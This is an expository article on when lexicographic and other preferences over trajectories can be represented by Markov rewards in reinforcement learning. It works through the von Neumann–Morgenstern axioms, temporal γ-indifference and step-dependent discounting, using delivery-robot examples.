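# Lexicographic preferences and the axioms under which Markov reward can represent goals

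## Rewards, trajectories and the four axioms of expected utility

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each step the agent receives a number called the reward, and it learns to make the total reward large. The designer uses rewards to specify the goal. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and a robot in a maze might get −1 for every second until it finds the exit.

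Some goals fit this format less easily. Suppose a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements must never hurt anyone and should also be quick. The designer could subtract 1 for each minute a delivery takes and 1,000 for each injury, but then saving a thousand minutes would make up for hurting one person, which conflicts with "never". The designer seems to want a strict priority, or lexicographic preference, in which the first objective decides and the second counts only when the first is exactly tied. If each plan is described by the chance that it hurts nobody and the number of parcels it delivers per day, then (0.999, 20) ranks above (0.998, 200) because 0.999 is larger than 0.998, regardless of the number of parcels.

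Whether one number per step can express such a goal depends on which conditions the designer's preferences satisfy. Four of these conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who developed them in the 1940s as part of game theory. Reinforcement learning researchers have since added a fifth, about time.

### Rewards in a Markov decision process

The usual model of a task like the robot's is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (where the robot is, how full its battery is, who is standing in front of it), a set of actions (drive, turn, wait) and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that a state must contain everything about the past that bears on what will happen, so if you know the present state and action, knowing the earlier history doesn't improve your predictions. The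 model also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each step.

A policy is a rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. A trajectory is a finite sequence of steps, each with an observation (or state) and an action. Some papers call a trajectory a history.

What the agent maximises is, in the most common version, the expected value of the discounted return:

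G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step it is delayed. With γ = 0.5, the rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 give a return of 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2; with γ = 1 they give 5. Discounting can also keep the return finite in a task with no end. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 10 with γ = 0.9. The formula is also recursive, since the return from any step equals the reward for that step plus γ times the return from the next.

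In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) let the discount factor γ depend on the step instead of keeping it constant, so one formula covers several objectives that textbooks treat separately. If γ is 1 everywhere, the agent maximises total reward. If γ is constant and below 1, the result is the formula above. If γ drops to 0 at some step, nothing after that step counts, which is how the formula handles tasks divided into separate episodes.

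A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Two robots that have just driven past the same pedestrian on the same corner get the same reward, whatever they did earlier. Markov rewards are attractive largely for computational reasons. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that such rewards suit dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem one step at a time, and so fit many existing algorithms for planning and learning.

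All of this rests on an assumption that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, named the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Bowling and colleagues consider it alongside John McCarthy's view of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. They also acknowledge a natural doubt, using the example of a driverless taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. It is not obvious that one number can represent all the trade-offs among those three, and it is even less obvious when the designer does not want to trade safety at all.

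### Goals as preferences over lotteries

Testing the hypothesis requires an account of goals that isn't already given in terms of rewards. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of "7" means nothing on its own. A reward is notation that gets its meaning from the preferences it represents, much as a sentence gets its meaning from the state of affairs it describes. Two reward functions with different numbers can therefore represent the same goal.

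Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) observe in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that starting from preferences reverses the usual order of work. Researchers commonly pick an objective because it looks sensible and then study its properties. The axiomatic approach starts with assumptions about what someone prefers and works out which objective follows.

Preferences can be defined over policies or over trajectories. In 2021, David Abel and others defined them over policies, which they sorted into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues worry that a goal of that kind requires too little intelligence, because the agent would only have to carry out the policy that the goal already specifies. They define preferences over trajectories instead, which describe what happens. A designer can rank "parcel delivered in ten minutes, nobody hurt" above "parcel delivered in ten minutes, cyclist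 knocked over" without having seen a street map. The environment then determines which trajectories are possible and how likely they are.

The designer who holds the goal may see more than the agent does. For example, an injury report may reach the designer a day after the robot has driven on. Bowling and colleagues therefore treat two cases, one in which the preferences are over trajectories of the agent's own observations and one in which they are over trajectories of the designer's. The mathematics is much the same in both. The designer cannot state a goal about something that appears in neither set of observations.

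An agent never gets to pick a trajectory outright, however. It picks a policy, and the environment does the rest. Suppose the robot comes to a corner where the pavement is clear with probability 0.9 and someone is in the way with probability 0.1. Its policy is to drive if the way is clear; if someone is there, it waits with probability 0.75 and edges past with probability 0.25. After one step there are three possible trajectories:

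- clear, drive: 0.9
- person, wait: 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075
- person, edge past: 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

If the person has moved on by the next step with probability 0.6, the two-step trajectory "person, wait, clear, drive" has probability 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.045. The probability of a trajectory of any length is likewise the product of the environment's probability for each observation and the policy's probability for each action. Together, these probabilities form a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories (or over any other kind of outcome). A more cautious policy that always waits produces a different lottery over the same trajectories, so choosing between policies means choosing between lotteries.

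A ranking of single trajectories does not settle that choice. Suppose, as in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), that someone prefers x to y and y to z. The ranking does not determine whether they should take y for certain or a coin toss between x and z, because it does not record how much better x is than y. Putting numbers on the ranking does not help if the numbers reflect only the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares a coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. If the top outcome is relabelled 10 instead of 5, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second average rises to 5 and the second toss looks better.

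This is why the theory starts from a preference relation over lotteries. For two lotteries A and B, A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that A is strictly better, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. For tasks with no natural end, Bowling and colleagues cut both policies off after n steps, compare the two resulting lotteries, and count one policy as at least as good as the other if its lottery is at least as good for every n from some point onwards. A robot that starts the day by charging its battery will look worse than its rival for the first half hour, but that does not matter if it stays ahead from then on. They present this as one simple way of handling endless tasks, and others exist.

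### The four axioms

Completeness requires that any two lotteries can be compared: for all A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The robot's designer must either prefer one of a scuffed parcel in ten minutes and a perfect one in thirty, or judge them equally good. Having no view violates the axiom, yet plenty of people would say they have no view on certain comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read against two more people living to the age of sixty. For economists who identify preference with choice, completeness holds automatically, since one does choose something in the end. Most philosophers think preference is a kind of judgement, and many of them deny that rationality requires a judgement about everything. A common compromise, due to Richard Jeffrey, is that one should at least be able to fill the gaps without violating the other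 axioms.

Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. A designer who thinks the canal route at least as good as the high street, and the high street at least as good as the ring road, must think the canal route at least as good as the ring road. The best-known defence is the money pump. Suppose someone owns A, thinks B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. They will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. They now have A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. The argument assumes that people will trade whenever the new thing is at least as good as the old.

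Larry Temkin challenges transitivity in a different way. Perhaps speed is what matters in comparing cars A and B, safety in comparing B and C, and looks in comparing A and C, so the three preferences need not be transitive. John Broome answers that the value of a fully described car should not depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the buyer experiences the car, that change belongs in the description. Broome's answer seems easier to accept for trajectories than for cars, since a trajectory is already a record of what happened, and a designer can add anything they find missing.

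Independence takes a little more unpacking. Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that draws from A with probability p and from C otherwise. The axiom is that, for every p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C.

Suppose the designer prefers the canal route to the high street, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the customer cancels before the robot sets off. The cancelled delivery is the same for either route, so the designer should still prefer the canal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh support this with a thought experiment in which a coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. If it landed on C, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and if it did not, the choice is just between A and B, for which the preference is already known. Shakerinava and colleagues liken the independence axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, which removes the same term from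 both sides. Bowling and colleagues recall that many economists once found the axiom implausible and so doubted von Neumann and Morgenstern's whole result.

Continuity is the condition that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then there is some probability p for which

pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

Let A be delivery in ten minutes, B delivery in thirty, and C a lost parcel. A gamble between A and C is presumably better than B if the chance of loss is minute, and worse if it is large. Under continuity, there is some probability of loss at which the gamble and B are equally good. More loosely, a small change in the odds never makes the value of a lottery jump. If C is instead a badly hurt pedestrian, a designer who gives strict priority to avoiding injury will deny that any such probability exists, and so will reject continuity.

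Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented how human choices depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model, which raises the question of how seriously to take these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal differs from behaving well in pursuit of it, and that the axioms concern only the expression. That seems right for a designer writing out what a robot is for. But the reply depends on the goal being expressible in a form that satisfies the axioms, and whether a strict priority can be expressed that way is in dispute.

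### The theorem, and how to build a utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem ties the four axioms to numbers. A preference relation over lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u, a utility, with two properties:

1. A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B);
2. the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability: u(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

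The theorem also establishes that if u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The proof is long established, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

One direction follows from arithmetic. If someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, completeness and transitivity hold because any two real numbers can be compared, and their order is transitive. Independence holds because the term (1−p)u(C) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Continuity holds because the break-even probability is p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)), unless A and C are equally good, in which case any p works.

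The other direction, from axioms to numbers, is more interesting because it includes a method for finding the numbers, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. The method measures how good a middling outcome is by finding an equally good gamble between a better outcome and a worse one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply this method to four outcomes, and their example carries over directly to the robot. Suppose the designer ranks four outcomes of a delivery from best to worst: ten minutes, thirty minutes, next day, parcel lost.

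The best outcome, "ten minutes", gets utility 1, and the worst, "lost", gets utility 0. By continuity, some gamble between these two is exactly as good as getting "thirty minutes" for certain. If the designer decides that this gamble has a 0.9 chance of "ten minutes", then "thirty minutes" gets utility 0.9. If the matching gamble for "next day" has a 0.6 chance of "ten minutes", then "next day" gets utility 0.6.

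| Outcome | Equally good gamble (ten minutes / lost) | Utility u | Same preferences on the scale 10u − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 1 / 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thirty minutes | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Next day | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.6 | −4 |
| Parcel lost | 0 / 1 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose a new route takes ten minutes with probability 0.8 and until the next day with probability 0.2, while the old route always takes thirty minutes. The new route has utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 and the old one has utility 0.9, so the robot should take the new route.

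The averaging follows from independence, which lets the designer replace any outcome in a lottery with something equally good. "Next day" is as good as a gamble with a 0.6 chance of "ten minutes" and a 0.4 chance of "lost". Replacing it with that gamble gives the new route a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 chance of "ten minutes" and a 0.08 chance of "lost". The same replacement gives the old route chances of 0.90 and 0.10. The routes then differ in only 2 per cent of the probability, where the new one gives "ten minutes" and the old one gives "lost". Independence also lets the designer ignore the 98 per cent they share, so the new route is better because "ten minutes" is better than "lost". The utility of a lottery is therefore its chance of the best outcome after the designer has replaced every intermediate outcome with an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. An outcome cannot have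 two different break-even points, because a gamble with a higher chance of the best outcome is always strictly better than one with a lower chance.

The last column of the table rescales the utilities, as the uniqueness clause allows. The outcomes now look like penalties, and the two routes score −0.8 and −1 instead of 0.92 and 0.9, but every comparison stays the same. The zero point and the unit are therefore free choices, and only the ratios between differences are meaningful. On either scale, the step from "next day" down to "lost" is six times the step from "ten minutes" to "thirty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that outcomes therefore have no absolute utility, and that two people's numbers can't be compared without further assumptions. Two designers could give exactly the same table even if one thinks a ten-minute delivery is excellent and the other thinks it is only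 the least bad outcome.

The recipe is practical, at least for a handful of outcomes. Bowling and colleagues build it into an algorithm that sorts the outcomes and then approximates each break-even point by repeated halving. The algorithm offers a gamble with probability one half, moves the probability up or down according to the answer, and halves the remaining range again. Ten questions determine a utility to about one part in a thousand. The theorem does not establish whether a person can answer the ninth and tenth questions honestly.

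### A reward that remembers everything

Take trajectories as the outcomes, and the theorem supplies a utility u for each of them. It is a short way from there to a reward. Choose the scale so that the empty trajectory, before anything has happened, has utility 0. Let h·t stand for the trajectory h with the step t added at the end. Then define the reward for taking step t after h as the change in utility that the step brings about:

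r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Over three steps the rewards add up like this:

[u(t₁) − 0] + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(t₁·t₂)] = u(t₁·t₂·t₃).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward along any trajectory equals that trajectory's utility. Maximising expected total reward therefore maximises expected utility, which by the theorem means following the preferences. No discounting is needed. As Bowling and colleagues remark, the reward hypothesis now holds trivially. Anyone who accepts the four axioms for a goal has already accepted that a single number per step can represent it.

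The reward r(t; h) can depend on the history h, so it need not be Markov. Suppose a robot passes a garden gate, where it either gets the customer's signature or finds nobody there, and then goes on to the doorstep. It should leave the parcel if it has a signature and carry it back otherwise. Let both trajectories have utility 0 as far as the gate. Leaving the parcel brings the utility to 1 with a signature and −1 without one, while carrying it back keeps the utility at 0 in both cases. The reward for leaving the parcel is therefore 1 or −1 depending on what happened at the gate, even though the robot sees and does the same thing at the doorstep. No Markov reward can favour the right action in both cases, because it would assign a fixed number to each action at the doorstep and so favour the same one every time.

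Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that under the four axioms alone, each trajectory is a separate item, unrelated to others that share most of its steps, and an agent that reaches the same state by two routes may have to remember which one it took to decide what to do next. For a robot with ten possible observations and four actions, a Markov reward consists of 40 numbers, one for each possible step. But the robot has 40⁵, or about 102 million, five-step trajectories, and each could have its own utility. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole trajectory, because doing so can require a complete record of the past.

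An MDP does not rule such cases out, even though its states contain everything needed to predict the future. At the doorstep, the view from the robot's camera may be enough to predict what will happen to the parcel, but not enough to tell whether leaving it there is right. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable that a state which suffices for predicting the future should also suffice for comparing possible futures. But this requires that the past make no difference to the ranking of futures, and none of the four axioms contains that requirement. Bowling and colleagues add a somewhat stronger condition, temporal γ-indifference, which requires that putting a step in front of two futures multiply the difference in utility between them by a fixed factor, the discount factor for that step.

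## The axiom about time that makes reward Markov

Temporal γ-indifference is a condition on differences in utility, which makes it awkward as an axiom. The other four axioms mention only preferences between lotteries, and utilities are derived from them. If the fifth axiom assumed utilities, nobody could judge it without already having the numbers the theory is supposed to derive. Bowling and colleagues therefore first work out how to compare utility differences using preferences alone.

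### Comparing differences without numbers

Suppose someone holds that A beats B by α times as much as C beats D. In utilities, this is

u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)).

Move the negative terms to the other side and divide everything by 1 + α, so that the weights on each side add up to 1:

1/(1+α) u(A) + α/(1+α) u(D) = 1/(1+α) u(B) + α/(1+α) u(C).

Each side is now the expected utility of a lottery, so the equation holds exactly when

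1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ~ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C.

The last line contains no utilities, and a person can check it by comparing two gambles. The delivery outcomes have utilities of 1 (ten minutes), 0.9 (thirty minutes), 0.6 (next day) and 0 (lost), so the step from "next day" down to "lost" is six times the step from "ten minutes" to "thirty minutes". This means the designer is indifferent between two gambles. The first gives a 1/7 chance of "next day" and a 6/7 chance of "thirty minutes". The second gives a 1/7 chance of "lost" and a 6/7 chance of "ten minutes". Both have an expected utility of 6/7.

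Now let t be a single step, such as waiting at a kerb, and write t·A for the lottery in which t happens first and A follows. The aim is to require that t·A beat t·B by γ(t) times as much as A beats B. Substituting these into the formula gives the axiom. For every step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

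In the left gamble, A comes after the step and B comes at once, and the right gamble swaps them. If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses, and it makes no difference which future is delayed. If γ(t) is smaller, the choice between A and B matters less after the step than before it, so the gambles put more weight on the delayed future to compensate.

Suppose u(A) = 10 and u(B) = 4, and t is a step with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Then t·A has utility 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and t·B has utility 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The left-hand gamble is worth (10 + 0.9 × 4)/1.9 and the right-hand one (4.6 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9. Both equal 13.6/1.9, or about 7.16. If the weights used 0.5 instead of 0.9, the left-hand gamble would be worth 8 and the right-hand one 6.4, so the indifference would fail. The preferences therefore determine the discount factor, and an engineer who picks one for convenience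 may be changing the goal.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) for each step such that the utility, scaled to give the empty trajectory 0, obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

They call this the Markov Reward Theorem, because r(t) and γ(t) depend on the step alone.

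The proof is short. The four axioms already supply a utility, so take the expected utility of both sides of the fifth axiom and multiply by 1 + γ(t):

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A),

which rearranges to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

This holds for every B, including the empty trajectory, for which t·B is just the step t and u(B) is 0. So u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A). The formula follows if we define the reward r(t) as u(t), which is what the step would be worth if nothing came after it.

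Conversely, the formula implies that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t). Setting them equal, rearranging, and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the indifference between the two gambles. The other four axioms hold because the preferences are determined by expected utility.

Applying the formula repeatedly to a trajectory of three steps gives

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃),

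which is the discounted return, except that each step brings its own factor. A robot with 40 possible steps needs 40 rewards and 40 factors, where the four axioms alone could require a separate utility for each of its 102 million five-step trajectories. The robot that should leave a parcel only if it got a signature at the gate falls outside the theorem. The signature reverses the ranking of "leave it" and "carry it back", and no factor between 0 and 1 can turn a positive difference into a negative one.

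The theorem also determines the rewards up to multiplying them all by the same positive number. Adding a constant to a utility leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but setting the empty trajectory's utility to 0 fixes that constant. Adding a constant to every reward generally changes the goal, because longer trajectories collect the constant more often. For example, a robot that gets −1 per second until it finds the exit of a maze will hurry. If a designer adds 2 to every reward, the robot gets 1 per second instead and earns more by staying in the maze.

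### The route through memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached nearly the same formula a little earlier from an axiom that is easier to state. Memorylessness is the condition that, for any trajectory h and any two lotteries A and B that can follow it,

h·A ≿ h·B exactly when A ≿ B.

In other words, the past does not change how possible futures are ranked. The axiom contains no discount factor. One emerges anyway, thanks to the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Fix a step t and score each future A by u(t·A), its utility once t has happened. By memorylessness these scores rank futures, and lotteries over futures, exactly as u(A) does. So they are two utilities for the same preferences, and two such utilities can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. Call the constant r(t) and the multiple m(t), and

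u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A).

The argument works because memorylessness covers lotteries as well as single futures. Suppose delivery in ten minutes, delivery the next day and a lost parcel have utilities 10, 4 and 0, which become 10, 8 and 0 if the customer sends a message saying there is no hurry. A coin toss between delivery in ten minutes and a lost parcel has an expected utility of 5, so it is better than next-day delivery without the message and worse with it. This goal is therefore not memoryless, even though the message doesn't change the order of the three outcomes.

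Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also show that, under memorylessness, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that the state suffices to predict what happens next and every policy has a well-defined value. The agent's earlier actions only add a constant to its utility and multiply the utility of what follows by a positive number, and neither changes which continuation is best.

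They then strengthen the axiom twice. Each condition in this table implies the ones above it:

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | any u(h) | one per trajectory |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 | two per step |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | one per step |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end state) − φ(start state) | one per state |

Memorylessness permits some odd-looking goals. Suppose a robot takes either the canal or the high street to a bridge, then either a smooth road or a bumpy one to the customer. Taken separately, the canal is better than the high street (2 against 1) and the smooth road is better than the bumpy one (10 against 5). Now suppose the road's value is multiplied by 0.1 after the canal and by 1 after the high street. The canal and smooth road together are worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the high street and bumpy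 road are worth 1 + 5 = 6, so the trip made of the two worse halves is better. These preferences still satisfy memorylessness, because at the bridge the robot should take the smooth road whichever way it came.

Additivity rules this out. Let x and y be two trajectories that end in the same state. The axiom requires that

p(x·A) + (1−p)C ≿ p(x·B) + (1−p)D

exactly when

p(y·A) + (1−p)C ≿ p(y·B) + (1−p)D.

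Since C and D can differ, each comparison may involve a trade-off between a gain in one branch of the gamble and a loss in the other. Replacing x with y in one branch must not change the result of the comparison. Memorylessness prevents the past from reversing a preference, and additivity also prevents it from making the preference stronger or weaker.

Additivity implies that the multiplier m(t) is 1 unless every future that can follow t is worth 0. A coin toss between a future h and nothing is as good as a coin toss between nothing and h. By additivity, the two tosses remain equally good if the designer puts t in front of the first item in each, so a coin toss between t·h and nothing is as good as one between t and h. In utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) is not 0.

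Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. They offer a replacement, used alongside memorylessness, that seems easier to judge and that they trace to R. F. Meyer's work in 1976. If a morning and an afternoon can each be good or bad, the replacement requires the designer to be indifferent between a coin toss over "both good" and "both bad" and a coin toss over the two mixed days. Someone who dreads a day on which everything goes wrong will not be indifferent, so they cannot express their goal as a plain sum of rewards over states that don't record how the morning went.

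A plain sum can still represent discounting. If the designer lets the task end with probability 0.1 after each step, the expected return is the same as with a discount factor of 0.9. Additivity also means that the designer only needs to rank whole days that start at the depot. Everything else follows by subtraction, so the value of an afternoon is the value of the whole day minus the value of the morning.

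Path-obliviousness says that any two trajectories with the same start and end are equally good. It suits goals where only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and diving, where the manner of the performance counts. If some state leads to all the others, the axiom gives every state a potential φ, and a trajectory is worth the change in potential from its start to its end. For example, if φ is 0 at a depot, 3 at a bridge and 10 at a customer's door, every route from the depot to the door is worth 10, whether or not it crosses the bridge, and every round trip is worth 0. A delivery robot's goal of reaching the door without hurting anyone on the way satisfies the axiom only if the robot's state records injuries.

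### A discount factor of zero, and factors above 1

Bowling and colleagues state that, given the other four axioms, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness with any non-negative γ(t), and to additivity with γ(t) fixed at 1.

The equivalence with memorylessness fails when γ(t) = 0. Nothing after t counts in that case, so t·A and t·B are equally good for all A and B. But memorylessness requires t·A to be strictly better than t·B whenever A is strictly better than B. The theorem as stated includes zero, but its proof covers only positive factors, for which the theorem holds. The gap is small, but it matters because Bowling and colleagues use a factor of zero to mark the end of an episode. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh don't need a zero factor, because in their model the task itself can terminate, leaving no continuation to rank.

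Memorylessness allows the factor to be any positive number, but Bowling and colleagues cap it at 1. A factor above 1 means that a step makes the differences between later outcomes matter more. If a customer tells the robot that the parcel contains medicine, the difference in value between prompt and late delivery might double. That doesn't look irrational, so the cap needs explaining.

Economists studied this question first. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, examined how someone might rank consumption programmes over an infinite future. His main condition, stationarity, closely resembles memorylessness. It requires that putting the same first year in front of two programmes, and so delaying both, does not change which is better. Together with continuity and a requirement that consumption make some difference, stationarity implies impatience, a preference for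 having good things earlier, at least for broad classes of programmes. Real people often violate stationarity. Bowling and colleagues recall the person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but who would rather have the $100 once day 100 arrives. They do not address hyperbolic discounting, which produces such reversals.

Koopmans worked with programmes known in advance. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, brought in lotteries and obtained a formula that reinforcement learning researchers would recognise at once. If c is consumption now and y the stream that follows,

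U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y), with B(c) always below 1.

Here impatience holds for all programmes, and Epstein attributes this stronger result to uncertainty. The paper also contains the gambles behind temporal γ-indifference. Suppose y is better than y′, and each gamble is decided by a fair coin. A gamble between a delayed y′ and an immediate y is better than one between a delayed y and an immediate y′, because the delay falls on the worse stream. To get the familiar constant discount factor, Epstein must also assume that consumption from the third period on does not affect how someone ranks gambles over the first two. This seemingly mild assumption implies complete indifference to whether good periods come together or apart.

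If utilities are bounded and every sequence of steps is a legitimate object of preference, no factor can exceed 1. Suppose a step t had a factor of 1.1 and could repeat without end. Putting it in front of two futures a hundred times would multiply the difference in their utilities by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, and further repetitions would take that difference past any limit.

### Pitis's case for discounting by step

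*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) rejects the second of those premises. A chess player cannot play the same pawn move forever, so it makes little sense to ask how good that would be. Without such impossible sequences, the argument for a cap on the discount factor fails, and the factor can exceed 1 as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

The axioms behind this view concern different objects. Pitis ranks prospects, each of which consists of a state and a policy to follow from there. The argument is that a trajectory's uncertainty has already been resolved, so if a robot took a corner blind and met nobody, it is unclear whether to judge what happened or what could have happened. Ranking lotteries over trajectories partly answers this worry, since the lottery includes the branch in which somebody was standing there. Pitis acknowledges that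 prospects have a drawback too, because an agent only ever chooses between prospects that start from its current state, which makes comparisons across states hypothetical.

Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or the earlier history, and then adds three axioms to the usual four:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that lead to identical behaviour from a given state are equally good. What the robot would do in a street it never reaches doesn't matter.
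- Dynamic consistency: if one plan for the period after an action is better than another before the agent acts, it is still better once the agent has acted, before the result is known.
- Horizon continuity: following one policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching, as n grows.

The result is again a reward plus a factor times the expected utility of what follows, where the reward and the factor both depend on the state and action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler because it needs one extra axiom and a countable set of trajectories instead of a very large space of policies. Pitis's lasting contribution is probably an example showing why a single constant factor is not enough.

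An agent walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb. The second column below lists the utilities Pitis assigns to seven ways of walking.

| Way of walking | Intended utility | Constant factor 0.9 | Factor by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low for ever | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, jump at once | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Middle for one step, then jump | 70 | 70 | 70 |
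| High, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| High for one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| High for ever | 50 | −30 | 50 |
| Middle for ever | 0 | −20 | 0 |

With a constant factor of 0.9, the rows that end on the low path determine all the rewards. The reward for one step along the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and the reward for one step along the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeated forever, these rewards total −20 and −30, so the middle path ranks above the high path, contrary to what the designer wanted. No other constant factor γ below 1 fixes this, because the reward for a middle step exceeds that for a high step by 10 − 10γ, which is positive.

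Step-dependent factors solve the problem. If a high step has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, a middle step has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and everything else has a factor of 0.9, then all seven utilities are correct.

Pitis uses the same cliff to show that a factor above 1 can be harmless. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and raise the factor for a high step to 1.2. If it jumps to the low path after slipping, which is worth 80, its utility U satisfies

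U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. An agent that never slipped would collect an infinite total, but the chance of that is zero.

A designer who is sure that the agent will find the best policy can keep a constant discount factor, because Pitis also proves that for any constant factor below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility to the best policy and to each single deviation from that policy. In the cliff example, the reward with factor 0.9 gets the best choices right but ranks two inferior ones incorrectly. This error matters while the agent is still learning, because it then spends most of its time among inferior options.

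### Tasks without an end

All of these formulas, except those for prospects and infinite streams, apply to finite trajectories, while many agents are meant to run indefinitely. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless trajectory as the limit of the utilities of its finite beginnings. They assume that this limit exists, but with undiscounted rewards it often doesn't. If one robot delivers two parcels an hour and another delivers three, both totals grow without bound, so their limits can't be used to rank the robots.

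Bowling and colleagues use a rule that prefers one policy to another if it is ahead at every horizon from some point onwards, and this rule handles this case easily. Abel and Ho stress that the preference may alternate for a long time as long as it eventually settles, and that the rule is only one of the natural choices.

Some comparisons never settle. Suppose one robot delivers four parcels every other hour, starting in the first, and another delivers three in the first hour and two in each hour after that:

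| Hours | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the uneven robot | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Total for the steady robot | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The lead changes every hour forever, so neither policy ranks at least as high as the other. The rule therefore derives incomplete preferences over policies from the designer's complete preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories. With a discount factor of 0.9, the uneven robot ranks slightly higher, with a return of about 21.05 against the steady robot's 21.

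The same rule lets one formula cover average reward, where an agent maximises its long-run reward per step. If γ(t) is 1 throughout and one policy has a higher average than another, its lead grows in proportion to time, so it is eventually ahead for good. Bowling and colleagues prove this. They also show that when the averages are equal, each policy can be scored by subtracting the average from each of its rewards and summing the differences. If these sums converge, the policy with the higher sum is preferred. The uneven robot's sum never converges because it alternates between 2 and 0, so that comparison is unresolved.

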